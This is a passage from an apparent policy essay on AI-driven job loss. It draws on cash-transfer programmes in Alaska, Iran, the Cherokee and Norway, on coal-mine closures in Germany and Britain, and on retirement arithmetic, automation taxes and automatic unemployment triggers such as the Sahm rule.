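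*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) estimates how Alaska's dividend affected work by comparing the state with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble it before the dividend began. The share of people with jobs was about the same in both, but the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, higher in the real Alaska. Some of the additional part-time workers may have cut their hours, while others may not have worked without the dividend.

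Studies of lottery winners had suggested that the extra income from Alaska's dividend would by itself lower employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that people spent the dividend in ways that created enough jobs to make up for this. Consistent with their explanation, employment seemed to fall in industries that sell outside the state but not in those that depend on local customers, such as shops and restaurants. Small cash trials cannot detect such an effect. Another study, which compared Alaskans with each other, did find that the dividend reduced hours worked.

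The money has had few bad effects. *Universal Cash and Crime* (Watson, Guettabi and Reimer, 2020) found that substance-abuse incidents rose by 14% on the day after the payment and by 10% over the following four weeks. Property crime fell by 8%, violent crime did not change, and the differences over a whole year were small. The working paper *Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect* found that an extra $1,000 in the first months of life made a child 10% less likely to be referred to child protection by age three.

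In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40% of Alaskans said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives over the previous five years, and only 20% said it had made none. Yet by then the state had begun to cut it. Oil revenue had collapsed, Alaska had no income tax or statewide sales tax, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the legislature has to approve the dividend every year like any other spending, even though the law contains a formula for it.

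Voters did react. Mike Dunleavy promised to restore the dividend during his successful 2018 campaign for governor, and again when he won, according to The Cordova Times. In 2022, when oil prices were high, each resident received $3,284, including a one-off energy payment, and Dunleavy became the first Alaskan governor since 1998 to win re-election. Walker, who ran against him, thought the payment had helped. "It's hard to argue with money being sent out," he said, quoted in PBS's *Mike Dunleavy becomes 1st Alaska governor reelected since 1998*.

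But the cuts returned. In 2026, nearly 600,000 Alaskans were due to receive $1,000 each, plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, estimates in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* that the formula in the law would have given each of them about $3,900. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026) reports that the fund itself had grown to $91.9 billion and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely. The $1,000 dividend cost about a sixth of that $3.8 billion.

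The dividend had to compete with spending on schools and roads, and with the wish to avoid an income tax. Cutting the dividend to avoid a tax takes the same amount from everyone, and so a larger share of income from people who earn less. In *Once you see the math on this, you can't unsee it* (2026), Keithley calculates that the cut costs middle-income households two and a half times as large a share of their income as it costs the richest fifth. But people notice the cut less than they would a new income tax, because the dividend is paid once a year and the tax would come out of their wages every month.

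Persily (2026) complains in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer* that politicians still promise larger dividends every election year. Walker, running for governor again in 2026, instead proposed ending the dividend after a final payment of $10,000, according to *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026). That payment would equal ten years of dividends at the 2026 rate but less than three years at the rate set by law, and children would give up the most in future dividends.

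Alaska's dividend shows that popularity does not always protect a payment, but the dividend is a bonus rather than a livelihood. *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (White, 2026) quotes a financial adviser who suggests spending a third, saving a third and splurging the rest, which would not be sensible advice for people who needed the money for rent.

### Iran's monthly payments

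Iran came closer to paying people a meaningful income. For decades it had shared its oil wealth by selling fuel far below the world price, which encouraged waste and helped people with cars the most. In December 2010, the government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread and began paying almost every Iranian 455,000 rials a month, then about $45. The payments came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income.

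The price of rationed petrol quadrupled, yet there was little unrest. The government had paid the first instalments of compensation into people's accounts beforehand, so families could see the money, and released them when prices rose. It had also crushed a large protest movement the year before and posted police at petrol stations, so fear may have deterred some people from protesting.

*Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) found no evidence that the payments led people to work less. This result is stronger evidence than the one from Alaska because the payments were much larger relative to income.

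However, the higher prices did not bring in enough to pay for the transfers, so the government borrowed from the central bank to cover part of the gap. This added to inflation, which international sanctions then made much worse. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials. Although no parliament had voted to abolish it, by late 2019 it had lost about four-fifths of its purchasing power and was worth around $4 at the market exchange rate. When the government invited better-off people to give up their payments in 2014, only a few per cent of Iranians accepted.

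In November 2019, Iran's government raised the price of petrol overnight, by 50% within a monthly ration and by 200% beyond it. It promised to pass the proceeds on to 60 million people, but this time most of them had not yet been paid. Protests broke out in more than 100 towns and cities. The authorities shut down the internet for about a week, and security forces killed more than 300 people, according to Amnesty International, though other estimates are much higher.

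Iran's price rise in 2010 was larger in percentage terms than the one in 2019. The different reactions suggest that people will accept a painful change if compensation comes first and is large enough. But Iranians were also poorer in 2019, after a deep recession, and many protesters wanted an end to the regime, not just cheaper petrol.

### Casino profits and Cherokee children

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a self-governing tribe in North Carolina, opened a casino in 1997. It spends half the profits on tribal services and divides the other half equally among its thousands of members. In the early years, each adult received about $4,000 a year, and the tribe held children's shares in trust until adulthood.

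By chance, researchers had been following 1,420 children in the area since 1993, about a quarter of them Cherokee. The other children received no payments, so they could serve as a comparison group. Jane Costello and colleagues reported in 2003 that behavioural problems among Cherokee children whose families had risen out of poverty fell to the level of children who had never been poor. Anxiety and depression hardly changed. The parents seemed to have more time to supervise their children.

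*Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Randall Akee and colleagues, 2010) compared Cherokee children who were still young when the payments started with those who had nearly left home. In the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21. It also reduced by 22% the chance that a child had committed a minor crime at 16 or 17. Jones and Marinescu note that the study found no effect on how much parents worked.

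In later research by Akee and others, children from the poorer families were also more likely to vote as adults, while their parents voted no more than before. A secure childhood may therefore make people more willing to defend their payments by voting, but the effect takes a generation to appear.

These results are among the best for any cash payment, though they come from one small community and largely from its poorest families. Members of the tribe elect the council that controls the money, so they have far more say over it than most people would have over AI profits. Their income also depends on outsiders who earn wages and gamble some of that money, so a whole country could not live this way.

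### Norway's fund without a dividend

Norway has more oil money per person than Alaska but pays no personal dividend. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns a large part of the industry, and puts its net income from oil into a fund that invests only abroad. The fund is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each inhabitant. Governments follow a rule that the amount they spend from the fund, averaged over good and bad times, should be no more than the fund's expected real return, currently about 3% a year. The money pays for around a fifth of the state budget, including schools, hospitals and pensions.

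More than three-quarters of Norwegians between 15 and 64 have jobs, one of the higher rates in Europe. People receive services instead of cash, so they still have to earn a living, and the state still depends on their work and the taxes on it. However, about one in ten working-age adults receives a disability pension.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) warns that a falling labour share could have political effects like those of mineral wealth, because the owners of capital would become richer and more powerful. Mineral-rich economies tend to have low labour shares, large gaps in wealth and poor records on democracy. The paper mentions Norway as a counterexample. But Norwegians already had free elections, strong unions and a competent civil service when companies found oil there in 1969, so they could decide together what to do with it. A country with weak institutions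 could copy the rules of Norway's oil fund and still fail to follow them.

Norway also shows how much capital it would take to replace wages. It has the world's largest sovereign wealth fund and fewer than six million people. If it paid out 3% of the fund each year as a dividend, each person would receive about $10,500, roughly a sixth of an average full-time salary, and the state would have to find other money for its services.

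### Someone still has to work

| Place | Source of the money | How it reaches people | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf monarchies | Oil and gas | State jobs, subsidies, services | Foreigners in private firms, citizens in the state |
| Alaska | Investments built up from oil | Yearly cash | Residents |
| Iran | Dearer fuel, central bank loans | Monthly cash | Residents |
| Eastern Band of Cherokee | Casino | Cash and services | Members and people from outside |
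| Norway | Investments built up from oil | Public services and pensions | Residents |

Payments have helped to keep the peace in most of the Gulf for decades, and they have not made people in Alaska or Iran stop working. When the money falls short, whether peace lasts depends on how much people need it. Alaskans with jobs directed their anger at a governor, while many Iranians who could barely afford food risked their lives to protest. Governments may survive even such protests. In *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World*, the political scientist Benjamin Smith (2004) found that states heavily dependent on oil had more protests when prices slumped, but that their regimes were no more likely to fall. Smith later co-wrote the work on survivorship bias, which casts doubt on his earlier finding that oil protects regimes.

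None of these governments has had to deal with a population whose labour nobody needs, because even an oil state needs people to pump the oil. In the autumn of 1978, the shah of Iran had huge oil revenues and one of the largest armies in the region. Then the oil workers went on strike and cut production from more than five million barrels a day to less than Iran itself needed. By February 1979 the shah had left the country, the army had declared itself neutral, and his regime was gone. If machines did the work, only the people who kept them running could call such a strike.

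## How fast people can leave work

Suppose two countries each lose half their jobs to machines, one over forty years and the other over five. Both end up with the same machines and the same income to share out. In the slow country, nearly everyone who has a job can keep it until retirement. In the fast one, millions of people lose their jobs with mortgages to pay and decades before they can draw a pension, and the government has to find a new source of tax revenue at the same time.

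### The arithmetic of retirement

If people work from age 25 to 65 and every age is equally common among workers, one worker in forty retires each year. If firms don't replace retirees, they can cut jobs by 2.5% of the original number every year without dismissing anyone, which would halve the number of jobs in twenty years.

If nobody loses a job but nobody gets a first one, young people bear the burden. After ten years, no one under 35 has ever worked, and after twenty years, no one under 45 has. The weak hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI may be a mild version of this.

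Suppose that 10% of the original number of jobs disappear each year. After five years, half the jobs are gone. In that time 12.5% of the original workforce retires, so another 37.5% has to leave in mid-career. If instead 10% of the remaining jobs disappear each year, 41% of jobs are gone after five years, and about 28% of the original workforce has to leave in mid-career.

These figures assume that nobody dies, falls ill or emigrates before 65, and that no other work absorbs the people who leave. Other work usually absorbs some of them, but slowly. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) inferred from the incomes of affected Americans that 2.7% of workers in routine jobs moved to unaffected work each year, as did 1.8% of workers who faced competition from Chinese imports. At 2.7% a year, half of the routine workers would still be in the declining jobs after 26 years.

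Workers can change occupations more easily if they have time and other jobs to move into. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, compared two speeds of change in a model of American occupations. Under gradual automation, changes in employment absorbed about two-thirds of the shift in demand for labour, and workers who changed occupations made up for about half of their lost wages. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, employment would at first absorb less than a third of the shift, and changing occupations would recover only about a third of the losses. This is partly because AI affects similar occupations together. A bookkeeper could most easily move into payroll or auditing, but AI can do much of that work too. Fan used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to judge which tasks AI could do, so the estimates probably understate how many occupations are exposed now.

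Jobs could also disappear much faster in some years than on average, because new technologies tend to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If half of all jobs disappeared over twenty years along such a curve, the average loss would be 2.5% a year, which could be absorbed through retirement, but the loss in the steepest year would be nearly 6%. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), a simulation of workers moving between occupations, found that unemployment changed most sharply in the middle phase. Recessions could concentrate the losses further. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation come in the first year of a recession.

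Shrinking by attrition may also leave too few experienced workers. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which people learn in junior jobs and earn more later. When machines take the junior tasks, more of a career's earnings come late in life, so fewer people choose such careers and experienced workers eventually become scarce. If the machines are only slightly cheaper than the juniors they replace, the economy ends up producing less than before. The shortage matters only while senior work still needs people.

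### Two ways to close the coal mines

Coal mining in the Ruhr region of western Germany employed about 479,000 people in 1955, 143,000 in 1980, and 3,371 when the last mine closed in 2018, according to the World Resources Institute's case study *Germany*. British coal mining shrank much faster. *Job displacement costs of phasing out coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 200,000 miners, almost 90% of the workforce, lost their jobs between 1980 and 1994.

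| Mines | Period | Jobs lost | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | 1955–1980 | 70% | 5% |
| Ruhr | 1980–1990 | 31% | 4% |
| All German hard coal | 2007–2017 | 81% | 15% |
| Britain | 1980–1994 | about 90% | 15% |

In its last decade, German mining shrank about as fast as British mining had, but with hardly any dismissals. The industry was much smaller by then, with about 30,000 workers, and it had a plan, which Bernd Tönjes, who ran the mining company, described to parliament in 2007. According to Tönjes (2007), in *Steinkohlefinanzierungsgesetz*, planners had tested closing dates from 2012 to 2020 and found that the end of 2018 was the earliest that avoided dismissals. They assumed that the company would hire nobody and would help as many younger miners as possible into other work. They then set each year's coal output according to how many miners remained.

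Miners aged 49 or over with at least twenty years' service could stop work and receive a monthly payment until their pension began. The company moved about 10,600 others to different jobs within coal production. Miners also gave up wage increases and shared out shifts. According to RAG, the parent company, 5,706 were left by the end of 2017.

All this was expensive. IDDRI (2018), a French research institute, reports that domestic coal had cost much more than imported coal since 1964 and that the state paid the difference for more than fifty years. By one estimate, the phase-out cost 38 billion euros between 2006 and 2018, or more than a million euros for each miner employed at the end of 2007, although some of the money went to old pensions and damage caused by mining.

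In Britain, the miners bore more of the cost themselves. Rud and colleagues followed 2,152 miners and compared them with similar factory workers. In the year after they lost their jobs, the miners' earnings were 80% to 90% lower, and fifteen years later they were still 20% to 30% lower. Over those fifteen years, each miner lost four to six years' pay. In a well-known American study of mass layoffs, workers lost 1.7 years' pay over twenty years. The data on the miners do not cover self-employment, which some may have taken up, so their true losses could be somewhat smaller.

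Many British miners also lived on public money after leaving work. In 1991, about half of former miners said they had retired early or were permanently sick. Sheffield Hallam University research reported by Channel 4 found that the coalfields lost 222,000 male mining jobs between 1981 and 2004 and gained 132,400 other male jobs, while the number of men on incapacity benefit rose sharply. A German miner who left work at 50 was classed as a pensioner after a long career, rather than as ill like his British counterpart. Unemployed people become happier once they count as retired, so being classed as a pensioner may itself have benefited German miners.

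The damage in Britain has outlasted the miners' working lives. In *The State of the Coalfields 2024*, Fothergill, Gore and Leather (2024) found that one in six people of working age in the former coalfields was on out-of-work benefits. The areas had 57 jobs for every 100 residents of working age, compared with 73 nationally. Warehouses employed almost as many people as the mines had just before the 1984 strike, but many well-qualified young people had left.

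The Ruhr fared better, though not as well as its reputation suggests. Between 1960 and 2001 it lost 839,000 production jobs and gained 801,000 service jobs, which tended to pay less. WRI describes unemployment as relatively low, but Tönjes put the average rate in Duisburg, Gelsenkirchen and Herne at 16% in 2007, compared with 8.8% nationally. He was arguing against a faster closure, so he had a reason to choose the worst-hit cities.

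The decline of coal mining led to conflict in both Britain and Germany. British miners went on strike for a year from March 1984, police made more than 11,000 arrests, and the miners lost. In March 1997, German miners besieged the government quarter in Bonn over planned subsidy cuts, and Helmut Kohl's government softened the cuts within days. German coal mining still ended, but the miners could bargain over the timing.

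### When a whole economy changes at once

When a mining region loses jobs, people can move elsewhere and the rest of the country can help pay to support those who stay. East Germany came closer to the fast case in the arithmetic above. On July 1, 1990, it adopted the West German mark, converting wages at one to one. Its factories suddenly had to pay their workers in a hard currency and compete with western firms, and most could not. By 1993, about a third of all jobs had gone, a loss of roughly 10% a year.

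West Germany paid for the consequences with net transfers of around 4% of its GDP a year, which few countries could match. In the spring of 1991, about two million East Germans were on short-time work, many of them working no hours at all. Two years later, more than 800,000 had taken early retirement. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Leipzig in 1991, and in 1993 potash miners in Bischofferode went on hunger strike to save their mine. The new political order survived. But the number of births in the East fell by more than half within five years, and over the following decades well over a million more people moved west than east.

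This is probably about the best outcome to expect at such a speed. East Germans had a rich partner in West Germany, had voted for parties that wanted unification, and could find jobs in the west if they were willing to move. If AI displaced people everywhere at once, no unaffected half of the country could pay for them or hire them.

In Russia, which had no rich partner, male life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. Many men of working age died of heart disease, alcohol poisoning, accidents, suicide and violence. In 2009, David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee argued in *The Lancet* that the speed of privatisation was partly to blame. They compared post-communist countries and linked mass privatisation to a 12.8% rise in deaths among working-age men. They counted a country as having mass privatisation if its government handed over at least a quarter of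 its large state firms within two years. The link was weak or absent in countries where many people belonged to a church, union or other organisation.

John Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied that the result disappeared after reasonable changes to the analysis, such as allowing time for the policy to affect deaths or accounting for each country's earlier trend. They also found no such link when they compared regions within Russia. Other economists blame alcohol, because Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking had kept many heavy drinkers alive in the late 1980s, and some of the deaths it had postponed followed when it ended. But a 2017 study of Russian towns with a single main industry again found that mortality among men was about 13% higher where privatisation was fast than where it was slow. Comparing towns in one country rules out national causes such as the end of the alcohol campaign,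 though the towns that privatised quickly may have differed in other ways.

So rapid privatisation may have killed people, but the number is unsettled. Russia is also a poor comparison for mass job loss, because many firms kept their workers and paid them late or hardly at all. Its experience is better evidence of what happens when people's pay, savings and public services fail together. In East Germany, where far more people lost their jobs but pensions and benefits arrived on time, life expectancy soon began to rise.

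### Why places recover before people do

Losses of this kind can last even in a rich and growing economy. Chinese competition stopped intensifying in the United States around 2010, but in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that the places it had hit hardest still had less manufacturing, lower employment and lower incomes in 2019. For every 100 factory jobs lost to imports, other local work had made up for only 14. Cheaper goods made the country as a whole slightly better off, but they estimate that average real income fell in a substantial fraction of local areas.

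*Places versus People* (2025), by the three economists and two co-authors, followed individual workers and found that the number of jobs in exposed areas had more than recovered after 2010, although the share of people in work remained low. Most of the new jobs were in services such as health care and retail, and they went to young people and immigrants who had not been in the local workforce when the factories closed. Former factory workers seldom moved into them. The areas therefore adjusted largely through one generation of workers replacing another, at about the pace expected from retirements.

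Money for regions has done little to change this. Van de Loo (2019), in *Social Engineering for Coal Mine Closures*, summarises a World Bank review that found almost no examples anywhere in the world of single-industry mining towns that had fully recovered. Many were remote and had never had other employers, and the few local alternatives paid much less than the mine. Suppliers also cut jobs, and their workers rarely got compensation. The Ruhr had better conditions, with several large cities close together, and by 2014 it had 22 universities with more than 250,000 students. Displaced office workers will more often live in cities with many employers, which should help them unless AI is also reducing employment at those firms.

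### Helping people leave or move

Lowering the retirement age is the simplest way to reduce the number of workers. Each one-year cut removes one more age group, or 2.5% of the workforce, but only once. In the example where half the jobs disappear in five years, firms could avoid dismissals only if everyone over 50 retired. If the new retirees received 60% of an average wage, this would cost 45% of the total pay of everyone still working, on top of existing pensions. So early retirement on this scale is affordable only if most of the money comes from capital.

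Early retirement can also waste the abilities of people who could do other work. Germany now lets workers in its lignite (brown coal) industry retire at 58. idw, a science news service, describes a study of about 10,000 workers which concluded that helping them change jobs would be a much more efficient way to compensate them. That conclusion holds only if other jobs are available.

Shorter hours spread the loss of work across everyone, including the young. If the amount of work fell by a quarter over ten years, a 40-hour week could become a 30-hour week and nobody would have to leave. But if workers keep the same monthly pay, each hour of labour becomes more expensive, which is especially risky when a machine can do the same work. In 1982, France cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39, and most workers kept their monthly wage. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz estimated that 2% to 4% of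 the affected workers lost their jobs as a result. Volkswagen avoided this problem in 1993, when it agreed with the union IG Metall on a 28.8-hour week with lower annual pay instead of dismissing about 30,000 people. Transfers could make up for the lost pay without raising the cost of labour.

Under short-time work, which Germans call *Kurzarbeit*, a firm cuts hours for a limited period and the state replaces part of the lost wages. AI Frontiers credits it with helping Germany become the only large rich economy to avoid rising unemployment after the 2008 crisis. It worked because orders came back. In East Germany, where most orders did not, short-time work was in effect unemployment. A government that used it to respond to job losses from AI would have to guess which jobs would return.

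The United States has tried wage insurance for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to trade. Someone whose salary fell from $45,000 to $35,000 could receive half the difference, $5,000 a year, for two years. AI Frontiers reports that this raised the chance of employment by 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on benefits. Wage insurance makes lower-paid jobs more acceptable, so it helps only while such jobs are available.

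Retraining has a mixed record. NewClimate Institute (2022), reviewing former coal regions, found that support for workers had limited poverty and unemployment but had mostly failed to move people into secure jobs. The economist Benjamin Hyman found better results for Americans displaced by trade, by comparing applicants who happened to get strict or lenient case investigators. Those who got into the programme, which offered retraining and extended benefits, earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Fan found that cognitive skills carry over to new occupations better than manual ones, which should make office workers easier to retrain than miners. But a course takes a year or two, and at the current pace of AI progress nobody can be sure that the new occupation will still need people when the course ends.

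### Slowing the machines down

A government could make firms automate more slowly instead of helping people move faster. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that this could make sense even for a government that did not care about equality. A displaced worker who expects to find a decent job in three years would like to borrow against her future wages, but banks rarely lend to people without a job. Money in the near future is therefore worth far more to her than to the shareholders the firm serves. When the firm automates, it gives up income today for larger profits later, without considering that the workers who lose income need it now. In their model, the best policy at least halves the speed of automation while workers are moving, and ends once they have moved. The gain is equivalent to about 4% of consumption, which is more than the gain from giving each displaced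 worker $10,000.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another cost that firms ignore. Workers who lose their wages buy less, and most of what they stop buying comes from other firms. If ten firms share sales equally and one firm's layoffs reduce spending by $100, that firm loses only $10 in sales. A $90 tax would make it take the whole loss into account. The argument is weaker if the owners of the machines spend their extra profits, because that spending replaces the workers' spending.

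Lehr and Restrepo also recommend a tax on machines that do routine work, set at 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995 and falling to 1% by 2020. But they found no benefit from slower invention. A small tax raises revenue and stops only the uses of a machine that are barely worthwhile, so little output is lost. If the machine improves more slowly, firms lose output on every use of it.

A tax of this size might hardly slow AI. Suppose a firm automates a job as soon as a machine costs less than the worker. If the machine's cost falls by 10% a year, a 10% tax delays that moment by about eleven months. If the cost halves every year, the delay is seven weeks, and a five-year delay would require a 3,100% tax. The models by Beraja and Zorzi and by Lehr and Restrepo describe technologies that improved much more slowly than AI does.

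Limiting the number of machines would slow automation more. Some economists propose tradable permits for robots and computing hardware as a source of revenue, but the permits would also let a government decide how many machines firms could add each year. Governments have done much less so far. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea reduced its tax credits for automation, the canton of Geneva taxes automated tills, and Nevada has an excise tax on self-driving vehicles.

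Unions can slow the adoption of machines by bargaining. In 1960, dockworkers on the American West Coast let employers bring in machines in return for a $29 million fund that paid for early retirement and protected fully registered men from layoffs. Other dockworkers got no such guarantee. The union could make this deal because it could close the ports, so this kind of bargaining works best before the machines are ready.

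### The case against slowing

Delaying automation reduces output, and the loss grows over time. If automation would raise a country's output by 20%, a five-year delay loses as much as the country produced in one year before automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) examines a government that limits automation to maximize wage growth. The loss is small at first, but in the long run the economy forgoes almost all of what it could have produced. The lost output would include medicine, cheap food and the money for transfers. Slowing automation could also prolong the early phase in which wages have already fallen but there is little growth to fund compensation.

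If one country slows its adoption of AI, others might not, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries with more AI chips to outcompete the rest. If a country restricts AI in its own accounting firms, foreign firms that use it freely may take their customers, and the accountants would lose their jobs anyway. Germany subsidized its coal mines, but imports still overtook domestic production by 2001. A country could slow adoption at less risk in work that has to happen locally, such as nursing or teaching.

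Slowing the change also preserves jobs that may not be worth keeping. Mining ruined many men's lungs, and few people aspire to do data entry. Protecting an old industry can also keep new ones out. WRI reports that mining companies in the Ruhr refused to release land to other industries, and that years of defending coal delayed the region's recovery and made it more expensive. A protected occupation may also attract young people who will have to leave it later. Tönjes's company dealt with this by urging its younger miners to look for careers elsewhere.

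These objections apply much more to a permanent brake on automation than to a temporary one. Rymon (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to AI Human-Labor Automation*, expects such measures to delay automation only in the short term, and argues that people will still need substitutes for both the income and the psychological benefits of work. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if a government uses it to set up payments and new roles.

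### Who leaves first

Most real cases moved older workers out of work first. They need support for fewer years, they can call themselves retired, and their friends are retiring too. But they also have the experience that machines may take longest to replace. Making young people wait for jobs instead is easier politically, because people who have never been hired have no colleagues to strike with and no employer to blame. It is probably worse for stability, though, because a 25-year-old without a job may need support for forty years before reaching pension age.

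A better rule might be to let people volunteer. A firm or a state could offer a lifelong payment and raise it until enough people accept. Those who like their jobs least would tend to leave first. The answers to Jacobs's survey, though hypothetical, suggest that many people would leave voluntarily if the payment were secure.

However, the people who volunteer to leave may hold jobs that displaced workers cannot do. A nurse who wants to stop working makes room for a displaced accountant only if the accountant can learn nursing. Shorter hours avoid some of this mismatch, as do transfers between firms like those the German mines arranged. Older workers could also stay on part-time to train younger ones, which would keep the occupation open to new entrants.

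Relying on people to leave work by choice also has a limit, because one in five workers in the survey refused every offer. If 2.5% of the original jobs disappeared each year, enough would remain for all of these workers for 32 years, by which time most of them would have retired. At 10% a year, jobs would run short after eight years, and some people who wanted to keep working would have to stop or share a job.

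## Who steers the change

Germany's planners had eleven years to close the last coal mines. If AI displaces workers faster than that, and in most industries at once, officials may not be able to keep up. They could hand more of their work to AI, as firms do. But people who had already lost their economic role might then lose their say in government too, so it matters how much of the change people can continue to manage themselves.

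### Five steps

To manage displacement, a government has to notice it, decide on a response, pay people, correct its mistakes, and revise rules that no longer work. The times given below for these steps come mostly from the United States.

| Step | How long people have taken | What software or AI could do | What people might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Three weeks for the monthly unemployment rate, a year to declare the recession that began in 2007 | Follow payrolls daily | Privacy, and a say in what counts as harm |
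| Decide | Two weeks in March 2020, often many months | Apply a rule passed earlier, or draft options within hours | Public debate, and someone to vote out |
| Pay | Two to seven weeks in 2020 | Pay the same day | Discretion in unusual cases |
| Correct errors | Two years in Michigan, more than ten in the Netherlands | Check every case for signs of a mistake | An official who has to listen |
| Revise the rules | Sometimes decades | Simulate the effects of a change | The last word on what the rules are for |

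Governments are slow at these steps for different reasons. They are slow to count and pay mainly because their equipment is poor, which money can fix. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic also proposes better-funded statistical agencies, a small government unit to track AI through the economy, and a requirement that AI companies and other firms report how they use the technology.

Deciding and revising take a long time mostly because people disagree. According to *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, a post by the American workers' rights organisation NELP, bipartisan commissions have recommended the same basic improvements to unemployment insurance since 1980. Congress had advice, and getting it faster from a machine would probably not have changed many votes. According to Brookings (2026), AI's effects on work were barely on the policy agenda until that year, when an election produced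 a flurry of proposals that amounted to "a soup, not a plan".

### What "automating" can mean

An automatic trigger is a rule that starts or raises a payment when a statistic crosses a set threshold. People still choose the policy, but they do so in advance. In automated administration, software applies the rules to individual cases, for example by calculating each claimant's payment. In delegated judgement, an AI system chooses the policy.

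A law that gives every adult an extra $500 a month once unemployment passes 8% has a trigger. Using a computer to find everyone's bank account and send the money is automated administration. If an AI system could decide that $400 was enough this year, or that parents should get more than other people, the government would have delegated its judgement.

A government can have any one of these without the others. Governments made automatically triggered payments before they had modern computers, and software can administer a payment that parliament votes on every month. The distinctions are not always clear, though. Officially, a program that scores claimants for fraud risk only helps to administer the rules, but in practice it determines which claimants officials distrust.

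### How a trigger works

The economist Claudia Sahm, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed a trigger for recessions. The government would pay everyone a lump sum when the three-month average of the unemployment rate had risen at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous twelve months. Here is an example in which unemployment had been steady at 4%:

| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Rise above the low |
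|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| April | 4.3% | 4.1% | 0.1 |
| May | 4.6% | 4.3% | 0.3 |
| June | 4.9% | 4.6% | 0.6 |

The June figure comes out in early July, so the payments could start about three months after the first layoffs, without a vote. Sahm set the total at 0.7% of GDP, or a little over $600 per person in today's United States. Further yearly payments would follow only if unemployment had risen by at least 2 points in total.

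The rule has a good record at detecting recessions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* reports that the rule gave a signal by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. It gave a false alarm in 1976, and another signal in July 2024, when the rise was 0.53 points but no recession followed. Unemployment had risen in 2024 partly because more people were looking for work. A false alarm would cost the government one unnecessary payment, which is better than missing a crisis.

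Unemployment insurance in the United States already has a trigger. Most states normally pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, and people can get another 13 or 20 weeks when their state's unemployment passes certain thresholds. But as Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022) explain in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, the thresholds are so strict that this rarely happens. Congress has instead voted for temporary extensions in every recession for forty years.

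Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors simulated common proposals for better triggers for extending unemployment benefits, and found that they would cost hardly more than the extensions Congress ends up passing anyway. The main gain would be certainty, because Congress now often decides at the last minute or after benefits have run out. "That kind of uncertainty is costly to people", Jonathan Gruber says in MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*. One drawback in the simulation is that triggers that respond at the very start of a recession extend benefits in places where the labour market is less weak than it has usually been during extensions. AEI, a conservative think tank, objects that one set of proposed triggers would have greatly expanded federal payments during the last two big downturns.

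### When the number misses the harm

All these triggers are designed for a shock that comes quickly and then passes. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points a month, it would rise by only 0.48 points in any twelve months. Sahm's rule would never give a signal, even as unemployment went from 4% to 8.8% over ten years.

The existing American trigger has the opposite problem, because it can end extra weeks of benefits while unemployment is still high. It usually requires the unemployment rate to be at least 10% or 20% higher than in the previous two years. If unemployment jumped from 5% to 10% and stayed there, the extra weeks would end after about two years. Congress had to relax this condition temporarily in 2010.

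The unemployment rate also leaves out people who give up looking for work. In a town where 60 people have jobs and 3 are looking for one, unemployment is 3 out of 63, or 4.8%. If five workers lose their jobs and don't look for new ones, it becomes 3 out of 58, or 5.2%. The town has lost one job in twelve, but the rate has risen by less than half a percentage point. A graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring does not count as unemployed either, and weak hiring of young people is the main effect of AI that researchers suspect so far.

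A proposal from the pandemic shows how automatic triggers could hurt people. Equitable Growth's *How to replace COVID relief deadlines with automatic 'triggers'* describes a benefit of $600 a week that would have fallen in steps and stopped in a state once its unemployment was below 7.5%, with national unemployment below 5.5% and declining. That makes sense when people are returning to work. But unemployment would also decline if people had given up looking for work, and the trigger would then end their payments.

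Anthropic would use the unemployment rate as the main trigger because it is published regularly and widely understood, but it also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of income. Labour's share would reflect much of the harm that unemployment figures miss, but it comes out only quarterly, and statisticians revise it for years. A government could use unemployment to start emergency payments and labour's share to adjust permanent ones.

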